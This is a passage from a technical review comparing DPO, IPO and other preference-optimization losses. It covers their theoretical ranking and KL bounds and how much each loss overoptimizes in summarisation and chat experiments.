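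Their remedy is to subtract an offset γ from the margin inside the loss. If a pair is in the wrong order, then m − γ is at most −γ, and a loss that never increases with the margin must be at least f(−γ) there. It follows that

ranking error ≤ average of f(m − γ) / f(−γ).

The full theorem bounds the excess ranking error by the excess loss divided by f(−γ), plus a term for the model's inability to meet the offset. For the logistic loss, f(−γ) is 0.69 with no offset and 5.01 with γ = 5, so the same excess loss adds about a seventh as much to the bound when γ = 5.

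But the offset also raises the loss. A pair at m = 5 contributes 0.01 to the simpler bound with no offset and 0.14 with γ = 5. For the logistic loss, a larger offset loosens that bound on every correctly ordered pair and tightens it only on incorrectly ordered pairs. For the exponential loss, Mohri and Zhong show that the offset cancels out of the bound.

They also prove that the guarantee holds even without an offset when the dataset is finite, its labels are consistent and the model can scale up its outputs freely. Margins can then grow past any threshold. This growth in scale, which was a by-product in Soudry and colleagues' work, ensures the right order here.

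### When the offset is out of reach

A model may be unable to produce margins as large as the offset γ. If the largest margin it can reach is K, the bound can't fall below f(K − γ)/f(−γ), even when every pair has margin K. Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile, and a lower value means a stronger guarantee. For a loss of the form max(0, 1 − m)^k, the profile equals (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k when the offset is larger than K. For the logistic loss, it is roughly 1 − K/γ. The exact values for K = 2 are as follows.

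| Offset γ | Hinge (k = 1) | Logistic | Truncated squared (k = 2) | Cubic hinge (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Mohri and Zhong conclude that the cubic hinge gives the best guarantees for a model of limited capacity, followed by the truncated squared loss and IPO, and then the logistic loss. The table agrees with that order, but every column rises towards 1 as the offset grows. They describe the cubic hinge's profile as decaying to zero at large offsets, which conflicts with their own formula. More importantly, every pair behind these numbers has a margin of 2 and is in the right order, so the true ranking error is zero in every cell. The profile compares how much can be proved about each loss and doesn't measure how many mistakes a model trained with it will make.

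The cubic hinge does better because it rises so steeply below its target. It is flat above the target, so it is a saturating loss. This part of the theory therefore supports pushing hard on pairs that fall short of the target, but gives no reason to keep pushing once they reach it.

IPO fits the theory less well than its place in the ordering suggests. The theorem assumes a non-increasing loss, but the squared loss increases once the margin passes its target. The average loss is still an upper bound on the ranking error, because every pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 1. But a correctly ordered pair at m = 5 has a loss of 16, so such pairs can push the bound well above 1, the largest possible ranking error.

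### The test on HH-RLHF

To check the ordering, Mohri and Zhong trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a required margin of 1.0. They restricted the model's capacity with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them, here of rank 8. After 550 steps, the average results over five runs were:

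| Loss | Final ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 71.6% |
| Squared (IPO) | 94.5% |
| Cubic hinge | 99.7% |

The differences are far larger than the variation between runs, which was about one percentage point or less. They are hard to attribute to capacity, because all three losses trained adapters of the same rank and the cubic hinge satisfied nearly every pair. The logistic loss most likely fell short because it pushes less hard.

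If the required margin enters as an offset, the cubic hinge starts with a push of 12 and the logistic loss with 0.73, and this test used the same learning rate for all the losses. An optimizer such as Adam would cancel a constant factor, but not the difference in how the losses weight pairs. The cubic hinge pushes a pair at m = −1 more than twice as hard as a pair at m = 0, whereas the logistic loss pushes it only 1.2 times as hard. Mohri and Zhong credit the cubic hinge's larger gradients on pairs that fall short of the margin.

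The paper doesn't specify whether the pairs used to measure accuracy were held out from training. Human preference labels are noisy, so an accuracy of 99.7% probably reflects a close fit to the training pairs, including the mislabelled ones. If so, the test shows that steep losses fit labels faster, but it doesn't show that they order new pairs better.

### How large should the margin be?

For the logistic loss, Mohri and Zhong estimate the offset that minimises their bound. Measured on the scale of h, it is

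γ* ≈ K + (1/β) log(ε/(βK)),

where K is now the largest h that the model can reach and ε is the excess loss. Because a language model's outputs have no fixed ceiling, they reason that K is very large in practice and recommend an offset as large as the stability of training permits.

With β = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and K = 100, the formula gives an offset of about 47. This K is modest compared with the values of h in the hundreds that Xu and colleagues observed under DPO. Training a pair to meet that offset multiplies the odds of its chosen response by about 10^20. The derivation includes no penalty for this increase, because ranking error depends only on signs.

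In the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept improving after true quality had begun to fall. A bound on ranking error could hold throughout such a run, because it covers pairs drawn from the same source as the training data. Quality depends on the responses that the model now writes, and a larger h can take those further from anything the raters compared. The recommendation of a larger h may be right for a reward model, which only has to order responses, but the bound leaves out the main risk for a model that also generates them. Mohri and Zhong do not recommend large offsets everywhere, and their method, SA-DPO, uses a smaller offset when the two responses are similar.

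### A bound that gets worse as margins grow

The most recent statistical theory of DPO gives some reason to limit the margin. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure success by contextual preference accuracy, which is reward accuracy averaged over the population of raters and pairs instead of a fixed set of labels. If 73% of raters agree on every pair, no model can score above 73%.

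Using standard results on the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues show that

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. This guarantee is compatible with Mohri and Zhong's impossibility result because the two results measure excess loss from different baselines. Mohri and Zhong compare a model with the best model its architecture allows, whereas Wills and colleagues compare it with the best possible predictor of any kind. For the pair of near-identical responses with a unanimous label, the lowest possible loss is zero, so a model with a loss of 0.69 has an excess loss of 0.69. That is too large for the inequality to guarantee anything about the model's accuracy.

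The inequality works in only one direction. For pairs on which 73% of raters agree, the expected logistic loss is lowest at m = 1, where it is 0.58. If training pushes these pairs to m = 5, the expected loss on labels from new raters rises to 1.35, while accuracy stays at 73%.

Margins enter the theory directly when Wills and colleagues turn to finite datasets. To keep the loss bounded, they clip each response's implicit reward to between −B and B, which limits the margin to 2B in either direction. One term in their bound on the excess loss is then

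2 log(1 + e^(2B)) × √(log(2/α)/(2n)),

where n is the number of pairs and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 60,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this is 0.024 when margins can reach 2 and 0.22 when they can reach 20. Allowing larger margins means that a single mistaken prediction can cost more, so the training sample says less about performance on new pairs. The clip can't be made as tight as we like, because the theory also requires B to be large enough for the true preferences. And since this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that models with larger margins do worse.

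Pushing further also can't remove an error that comes from giving each response a single score. With such scores, the log-odds of preferences must add up. When 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the log-odds are 1 each, so the share that prefers A to C has to be 88%. If the real share is 73%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the raters' order is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure such mismatches with what they call triangle-curl. They prove that, when the preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1, triangle-curl gives a lower bound on the excess loss that holds however large the network is.

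They state that high accuracy in their sense doesn't establish that the generated responses are better. Their analysis of how well scores can fit preferences also excludes pairs on which every rater agrees, because the log-odds of a unanimous preference are infinite.

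## Why can endless pushing override the pull towards the reference model?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, in which a larger β should keep the trained model closer to the reference. Azar and colleagues showed that on some datasets β loses this effect, because the reward implied by the labels is infinite.

### When one response always wins

Suppose every rater prefers response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is possible only if the reward gap is infinite. The formula for the best policy gives

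p(B)/p(A) = q(B)/q(A) · e^(−(r(A) − r(B))/β).

As the gap grows, the right-hand side falls to zero whatever β is. The optimal policy never produces B, even if the reference model gave both responses the same probability and β is 1,000.

Endless pushing can override the KL penalty because the penalty stays finite even when the policy drops a response entirely. A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of log(1/q(A)) from the reference, where q(A) is the reference's probability of answering A. If the reference was evenly split between two responses, the divergence is 0.69 and the penalty is 0.69β. A reward that grows without limit eventually exceeds this penalty at any β.

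When raters are nearly unanimous, β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. If 99% prefer A, the reward gap is 4.6, and the optimal policy multiplies A's odds under the reference model by 99 at β = 1 but only by 1.6 at β = 10. The pull towards the reference model weakens as agreement rises and disappears at 100%.

The problem arises even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Wills and colleagues note that even when a predictor can score every pair separately, its expected logistic loss is lowest when each score equals the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite here.

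Raters disagree, but a dataset with one label per pair can't record their disagreement. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the right margin is 1.39, but a single label makes one response look certain to win, and one time in five that response is B. Even with five labels for this pair, all five favour A about a third of the time. Azar and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be worse in finite datasets than in the idealised case.

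Other pairs can still limit how large a margin grows. The logistic loss has no finite optimum if the model can order every pair correctly at once, which is the separable case from large-margin theory. It does have one if the pairs contradict each other in ways the model can't resolve. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three margins must sum to zero, and the loss is lowest when all three are zero. DPO would then stay at the reference model. But a large language model can tell most pairs in a dataset apart, so it can fit many labels that a second rater would have reversed.

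### From a bounded reward to a finite target

To find an objective without this problem, Azar and colleagues wrote a general one, called ΨPO:

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

Here y comes from the trained model, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ of competing responses, and P(y beats y′) is the share of raters who prefer y. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If Ψ(a) = log(a/(1 − a)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term equals the average reward minus a constant, so the objective reduces to that of RLHF and DPO.

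This choice of Ψ has no upper limit and is very steep near 1. Raising a response's win probability from 99% to 99.33% increases Ψ by as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

IPO uses the identity function instead, Ψ(a) = a. The reward of a response is then its win rate against μ, written w(y), which can't leave the range from 0 to 1. For any two responses, the optimal policy has

h = (w(y) − w(y′))/β,

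so h can't exceed 1/β. In the unanimous example, let μ produce A and B equally often. A meets itself half the time, which counts as a 50% win rate, and beats B the other half, so w(A) = 0.75 and w(B) = 0.25. The optimum is h = 0.5/β. Starting from an evenly split reference, the policy gives A a probability of 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. The preference is as one-sided as before, but β now controls how far the model moves.

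The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows the win rates. If they were known, training could minimise the average, over pairs from μ, of

[h − (w(y) − w(y′))/β]².

Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with a label I, equal to 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost:

[h − I/β]².

Replacing w(y) − w(y′) with I changes the loss only by a constant, so the minimum stays the same, even though the average of I for a single pair is P(y beats y′), not w(y) − w(y′). This works across the whole distribution because h = s(y) − s(y′), where s(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)), and both responses are drawn independently from μ. When we expand the squares, preferences and policy appear together only in a cross term, which in both versions depends on the average of (2w(y) − 1)·s(y).

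Counting each recorded comparison once in each order, as described earlier, then gives the IPO loss, [h − 1/(2β)]², plus a constant. The loss's finite target, 1/(2β), therefore follows from a reward with an upper limit and isn't an arbitrary cap on the margin. The derivation requires both responses to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a dataset that deliberately pairs strong answers with weak ones.

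### Three responses, three comparisons

Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on a bandit, a problem with no prompt and a fixed set of responses, here y1, y2 and y3. The reference model was uniform, and the data had one comparison for each pair: y1 beat y2, y2 beat y3, and y1 beat y3. They trained one parameter per response for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. DPO converged to always choosing y1 at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to uniform as β rose.

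The squared loss has an exact solution here, with the log-probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 spaced 1/(3β) apart. For the logistic loss, the margin m between neighbouring responses rises under plain gradient descent at a rate of

dm/dt = (β²/3)[σ(−m) + σ(−2m)].

The table gives the resulting probabilities, using Azar and colleagues' convention for β. The last column shows what this equation predicts for the same number of steps and learning rate without Adam.

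| β | Squared: y1 / y2 / y3 | Logistic, in the limit: y1 | Logistic, 18,000 plain steps: y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.4% / 3.4% / 0.1% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 56.3% / 28.9% / 14.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 44.8% / 32.1% / 23.0% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 34.5% / 33.3% / 32.2% | 100% | 62.7% |

Under the squared loss, the gap for each neighbouring pair settles at two-thirds of the target and the gap for the outer pair at four-thirds, because the outer gap must equal the sum of the other two.

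The logistic limit does not depend on β, so it is the same in every row, but training takes longer to approach it when β is larger. Plain gradient descent would need about 28,000 steps to give y1 a probability of 99.9% at β = 0.1, 300,000 at β = 1 and 3 × 10^30 at β = 10. A large β can therefore keep any practical run from getting close to the limit.

In another example, Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushes a response with no recorded win to zero probability at any β. (The dataset printed for it has two opposite labels on the same pair, which would leave DPO at the reference, so it is probably a misprint.) They consider this case less disruptive but much more common in real data. A rejected response in a language dataset often appears in only one comparison, so it has no recorded win.

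### The tail of the loss decides

Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response experiment with six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to y1 under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, but stayed closer to uniform under the hinge, truncated squared and squared losses.

Whether the pushing ends depends on the shape of the loss at large margins. If the slope is negative at every margin and the model can widen all the margins together, widening them further always lowers the total loss. Changing β only rescales the margin m, so it can't create a minimum if the loss has none. If the slope reaches zero at some finite margin, pushing stops at a value of h proportional to 1/β, so a larger β leaves the model closer to the reference.

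Saturating losses differ in whether they bring the model back when its margin grows too large. In Tang and colleagues' form with β = 1, the squared loss has a single optimum, which gives y1 a probability of 56%. With the hinge and truncated squared losses, training that starts from the reference model stops at 67%. But these two losses are also zero at every larger margin, so they would not bring back a model that already chooses y1 almost always.

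### The curvature theorem

A bandit with three responses is weak evidence about a model that can write almost anything. Agarwal and colleagues proved a more general bound on the distance from the trained policy p to a benchmark policy p*. The benchmark minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, given how raters split on that pair. For the logistic loss with Bradley–Terry preferences, p* is the KL-regularised optimum that RLHF aims for.

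Let ε be the amount by which the trained model's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's. Then

average KL(p* ‖ p) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · Cε/c.

The constant c is the curvature of the loss as a function of h. Where a loss is nearly flat, a model can have almost the lowest possible loss while its h is far from the best value, so a small c weakens the guarantee. C measures coverage and is large when the dataset contains little information about the responses that the benchmark would generate. R is a limit on the size of h for every policy under consideration.

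The squared loss has a constant curvature of 2 on the scale of m. The logistic loss has a curvature of σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at m = 0, 0.0066 at m = 5 and 0.000045 at m = 10, falling roughly as e^(−m). Converting either curvature to the scale of h multiplies it by β². The truncated squared loss is curved only below its target. The hinge loss falls outside the theorem because the split among raters can't be recovered from its minimum. The best margin is 1 whether 60% or 90% of them prefer the chosen response.

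Agarwal and colleagues estimated these constants at the end of their own summarisation runs, where h averaged 73 under the logistic loss (β = 0.1) and 4.7 under the squared loss (β = 0.5). They list curvatures with respect to m, 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss. The theorem uses curvatures with respect to h, which are 0.0000066 and 0.5. With ε = 0.001 and perfect coverage (C = 1), the bound is 0.20 for the squared loss and about 5 × 10^33 for the logistic loss.

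Most of that enormous number comes from e^R, not from the curvature. R is an assumption that appears in the bound for both losses, so the theorem doesn't prove that the squared loss keeps h small. The evidence for that is the measured values. A useless upper bound also doesn't prove that DPO ends up far from its benchmark. Being close to the benchmark isn't always desirable either, since for a unanimous pair the logistic benchmark has h as large as R allows. The theorem does show that once margins are large, a low logistic loss is weak evidence about the policy, while a low squared loss is still informative.

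### Does the argument hold in real training?

Tang and colleagues reply that preferences over real responses are "almost never deterministic", so losses without a finite minimum should behave reasonably well in practice. According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found 20% to 40% noise in preference data. If that is the share of raters who would have chosen the other response, the best margins are between 1.4 and 0.4, and β has its usual effect on the optimum. This answers the case of unanimous raters, but is weaker for single labels, where the disagreement exists but the dataset doesn't show it for any particular pair.

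Azar and colleagues also report that DPO has trouble with split preferences, but this evidence is doubtful. In their four-response example, y4 beats each of the others 75% of the time, while y1 beats y2 99% of the time but usually loses to y3 and y4. At β = 0.1, IPO picked y4 and DPO picked y1, which they attribute to the lopsided 99%. However, when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 69% for y4 and 50% for y1. DPO's exact optimum would therefore also favour y4, and a large β would keep it near the reference because its reward gaps are finite. The reported failure probably comes from sampled labels or training rather than the objective.

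Another reply is that training stops long before any margin becomes infinite. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb the overfitting, and Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a limit on how far the parameters can move. Kruzhilov's stopping rule gives a finite final h for every β. The reply is correct about short runs, but it means that the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of steps restrain the model, which β was supposed to do. The AdamW runs described earlier show how little they may restrain h.

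Kruzhilov adds that DPO has no explicit KL term. Its β equals the KL coefficient of RLHF divided by the scale of the raters' noise, and the two can't be estimated separately from the labels. The same β could result from a weak KL penalty with consistent raters or a strong one with noisy raters.

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so the reward gap between winner and loser should also grow without limit. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because reward models underfit in practice, partly through deliberate regularisation. If a reward model stops at a gap of 3, the optimal policy multiplies the winner's odds by 20 at β = 1 and by 1.3 at β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO would reach the same policy if its training stopped at m = 3. On this account, RLHF is protected because it fits the labels less closely,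 and a separate reward model is just one way to achieve that.

Other comparisons support using a separate reward model but don't isolate this cause. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model to match the scores of an explicit reward model. This method performed similarly to DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a case with a sparse true reward, which RLHF recovers from far fewer samples than DPO. They also show that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the truth. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that the implicit reward itself causes DPO-based objectives to regularise sub-optimally.

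The squared loss has a cost of its own. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires it to match a model of choice in which

P(A beats B) = 1/2 + (r(A) − r(B))/2,

and they concede that this is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the formula predicts that 110% prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry predicts 94%.

This objection weakens the theorem more than it weakens IPO. Azar and colleagues do not assume that preferences are linear in reward, because they define their objective by win rates, which exist for any set of preferences. But win rates depend on the competing responses. If half of these are so poor that A and B always beat them, the gap between A's and B's win rates halves, and so does the optimal h between them, even though raters' preferences between A and B have not changed. Under Bradley–Terry, the logistic optimum would not change.

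With only a single label per pair, IPO also has the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true margin is small and weakens it on pairs whose true margin is large.

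## Do saturating losses overoptimize less in experiments?

At the same β, models trained with the squared loss overoptimize less than models trained with the logistic loss, while the hinge loss does no better than the logistic loss. When researchers tune β and the length of training separately for each loss, all the losses reach about the same quality. Much of the evidence comes from three studies that trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The studies disagree about how much saturation helps, largely because they held different things fixed.

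### The same β for every loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the logistic, hinge and squared losses. They used seven values of β for each combination of model size and loss, and each run made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, at four points during training and at the end.

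Every loss produced a hump. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also described these runs. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants u and v, it is

win rate = d(u − v log d),

which peaks at d = e^(u/v − 1). The formula had half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in d did about as well. The data therefore support a hump without favouring this particular formula.

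The losses differed mainly in how far they moved the model along the curve. At the same β, the squared loss generally ended at a lower KL divergence than the hinge and logistic losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline in quality. The hinge loss performed much like the logistic loss. With all three losses, the 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference than larger models did at the same β, and their quality began to decline almost at once.

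At the same nominal β, the squared loss restrains the model more than the logistic loss does from the start, which favours it in this comparison for a reason that has little to do with its finite target. The largest models may have avoided a decline only because they stopped short of the KL divergence at which it begins. To find out whether the curve of quality against KL divergence is different, we would need squared-loss runs that go as far from the reference model as the worst DPO runs.

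### A separate β for each loss

In an experiment of this kind, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of summaries. They used this judge to relabel the dataset and treated its judgments as ground truth when evaluating the results. They then trained small models, which they list at 110 million parameters, for 20,000 steps each, using six losses, a wide range of β and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, the judge compared the model's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the judge's feedback.

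For each loss, Tang and colleagues plotted the checkpoints from every β and every stage of training together, and the resulting curves were nearly the same. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, with peaks at about the same height and KL divergence for every loss. So the squared loss also overoptimizes if β is small enough and training is long enough. Each of the six losses could get close to the best quality with the right β and stopping time.

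Saturation affected which β worked best. When each β is judged by the 90th percentile of its checkpoints, the squared and truncated squared losses did best near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10. Tang and colleagues also describe β ≈ 1 as the best overall setting for the logistic loss, so that loss probably performs close to its best over a wide range of β. At small β, the median KL divergence was about the same for all six losses. At large β, it was lowest for the squared and truncated squared losses, higher for the hinge loss, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

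This design would miss small differences between the peaks. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The exponential loss looked slightly better than the rest, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

The second experiment used the original human labels, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared 2,000 summaries with those of the starting model. The peaks were again similar, but almost every loss now did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The tenfold gap between the best β for the squared loss and for the logistic loss had largely disappeared, so it isn't a fixed property of the two losses. The labels may explain the change, because a single model probably contradicts itself less often than a group of human raters, and contradictions limit the logistic margin. But the judge,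 the opponent and, according to the paper's figures, the size of the trained models also changed.

### A collapse under the logistic loss

Agarwal and colleagues found a much larger difference between the losses. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters for 20,000 steps and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with the starting model's. They tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss did about equally well at all three values, and they report its results at 0.5.

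Performance improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. With the logistic loss, it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak for the rest of the run. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same contrast when they removed the reference model and applied the two losses to raw log-probabilities.

The squared loss's average h of 4.7 on the last batch is odd, because its target at β = 0.5 is h = 2. An average h of 4.7 means an average margin of 2.34, so the average loss would have been at least (2.34 − 1)², or about 1.8, which is higher than an untrained model's loss of 1. The figure may be the average absolute value of h, or it may come from a run with a smaller β. Neither explanation would change the conclusion that the logistic loss moved the margins much further.

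Saturation may not fully explain the collapse, because the two losses were run at values of β that were not equivalent. Near m = 0, the logistic loss at β = 0.1 acts like a squared loss with a target of h = 20, ten times the target in the reported squared-loss run. But the squared loss did about as well at β = 0.1, where its target is 10, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain all of the collapse.

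The learning rate probably made the collapse worse. At 10^−4, it was three to ten times as high as in the runs by Tang and colleagues, who used the same optimizer, Adafactor. It also rose steadily over the first 2,000 steps, and the logistic loss peaked just as the learning rate reached its maximum. The squared loss remained stable under the same schedule, perhaps because it pulls back any pair whose margin a large step pushes past the target. Both runs also had a small explicit KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse.

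The judge's instructions are another possible cause. They described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", so the judge would have marked down any loss that made the summaries longer.

### Why the three studies disagree

Tang and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both trained for 20,000 steps, but quality declined under the squared loss only in the first study. The most likely reason is that the two studies used different ranges of β. A finite target protects quality only if the model reaches it before quality starts to fall. The smallest β that Agarwal and colleagues tried puts the squared loss's target at h = 10, while Tang and colleagues went down to β = 0.01, where the target is 100.

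Run length also differed, as the table shows. Its figures are based on an assumed 32 pairs per step for the two studies with longer runs and the same 92,000 pairs of data throughout.

| Study | Model size | Pairs processed | Passes through the data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | 92,000 | 1 | GPT-4 |
| Tang and colleagues, first experiment | 110 million | 640,000 | about 7 | the 11-billion-parameter model |
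| Agarwal and colleagues | 770 million | 640,000 | about 7 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |

The logistic run by Agarwal and colleagues peaked after about 64,000 pairs, or 70% of its first pass. Had it stopped after one pass, as the runs by Rafailov and colleagues did, it would have ended at about step 2,900, early in the collapse. A single pass can therefore miss most of the later damage, which makes any advantage of a saturating loss harder to detect. When β is small, however, even a single pass can be too long. In the runs by Rafailov and colleagues with the smallest β, quality usually peaked within the first quarter of the data, or 23,000 pairs.

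Small model size may explain some of the severity of the overoptimization. Both of the longer studies used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and overoptimization began earliest in the smallest Pythia model.

### Why the hinge loss behaves like the logistic loss

The hinge loss stops pushing at m = 1, yet it was similar to the logistic loss in the Pythia runs. This may be because most pairs never reached m = 1, which corresponds to h = 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. If two summaries have 40 tokens each, an h of 100 requires every token's log-probability to change by an average of 1.25, which multiplies or divides its probability by 3.5. That is a large change for one pass through the data at a low learning rate.

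Below the target, the hinge loss restrains the model less than either of the other losses. The table gives each loss's push as a share of its push at m = 0. Shares are the relevant comparison because Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimizer that, like Adam, largely cancels constant factors in the loss.

| Margin m | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 95% | 90% |
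| 0.5 | 100% | 76% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 36% | −50% |
| 3 | 0% | 9% | −200% |

While every margin is below 1, the hinge loss pushes all pairs equally hard, and the logistic loss pushes them roughly equally. The squared loss has almost stopped pushing by m = 0.9. On this account, the hinge loss would differ from the logistic loss only when β is large enough for many pairs to reach the target. But overoptimization is worst when β is small, and there the hinge loss does not prevent it.

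The results of Tang and colleagues fit this prediction. Their hinge-loss models had about the same KL divergence as the others at small β, and one between those of the squared-loss and logistic-loss models at large β. The truncated squared loss also supports the prediction, since it limited the KL divergence about as well as the squared loss did without ever pulling a pair back. Both squared losses push a pair less as it nears the target, which probably matters more than pulling it back after it passes the target.

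This explanation has limits. If every margin had stayed close to zero, the squared loss would have behaved like the other two. It kept the KL divergence lower in some runs, so many pairs in those runs must have covered a good part of the distance to the target. The explanation is also weaker for longer training. Agarwal and colleagues measured an h of 73 at β = 0.1, far beyond the hinge loss's target of 10, so a hinge loss would probably have stopped pushing most pairs in a run like theirs. The share of pairs with m above 1 in the Pythia hinge runs would settle the question, but Rafailov and colleagues do not report it.

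### Larger models and wider searches

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight preference-training methods on newer models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). They tried at least six values of β for each method in each setting, generally with several learning rates, and trained for one pass through the preference data. Most runs used UltraFeedback, and one set used TL;DR.

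After tuning, DPO and IPO performed almost equally well. On TL;DR, GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's summaries in 91.2% of cases and the IPO model's in 91.4%. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 19.0% and 19.1%, up from 2.6% before preference training. Among the eight methods used to train Mistral, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

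Whether a method was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than whether its loss saturated. Pairwise methods, including DPO and IPO, train only on the difference between the two responses, while pointwise methods raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods beat the four pointwise ones on every metric. If the eight methods were divided into two groups of four at random, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70 (p = 0.014). Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use up capacity by continuing to push pairs that are already easy. The usual criticism of the logistic loss is similar, but DPO, which uses that loss, was among the better methods here, along with IPO.

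These results confirm Tang and colleagues' finding that tuned losses perform alike. They are weaker evidence about saturation, because the best targets for IPO were so high. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the original IPO loss, whose target is h = 1/(2β). The table compares these targets with 2/β, the h at which the parabola that approximates DPO near zero reaches its minimum.

| Setting | DPO: best β | DPO: equivalent target h | IPO: best β | IPO: target h |
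|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 40 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 200 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 667 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 400 | 0.001 | 500 |

The two columns of h agree to within a factor of 2.5, so at the tuned values of β, DPO and IPO act much alike as long as the margins stay small. The paper does not report the h the models reached, but Kruzhilov's largest mean h, in a different setup, was 152. At that h, the 8-billion-parameter IPO run would still push with 70% of its starting force and the DPO run with 78%. If margins in these runs were that large, the target of 500 hardly affected the average pair.

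The runs may also have ended before overoptimization became a problem. On the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO and IPO both did best at the highest learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried. The study therefore doesn't show whether the stability that Agarwal and colleagues saw under the squared loss would appear in long runs on larger models.

The best target depends on the setup. On TL;DR alone, the best squared-loss target was about h = 1 in the first experiment by Tang and colleagues, between 1 and 10 in their second, and 100 for Gorbatovski and colleagues. Tang and colleagues' first experiment used about seven passes through the data, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used only one. This is consistent with longer runs needing lower targets, though the models and learning rates also differed.

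Hugging Face also tuned each method separately in *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*. It ran DPO, IPO and KTO under several hyperparameter settings on two open chat models, Zephyr and OpenHermes. KTO is a method that can learn from single responses labelled good or bad.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested a hinge loss, which Gorbatovski and colleagues did not, in an automated search described in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to write new loss functions as code, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each one, and scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 also grades. They gave GPT-4 each score before it proposed the next loss. The search covered about 100 losses, all at β = 0.05.

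The model trained with the logistic loss scored 7.888 out of 10, and the one trained with the hinge loss scored 7.881. Hugging Face's official DPO model, which Lu and colleagues were reproducing, also used the logistic loss but scored 7.810. The gap between the two logistic-loss models was therefore about eleven times the gap between the logistic and hinge models. The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 were 12.8% for the logistic loss, 13.2% for the hinge loss and 14.7% for the official DPO model.

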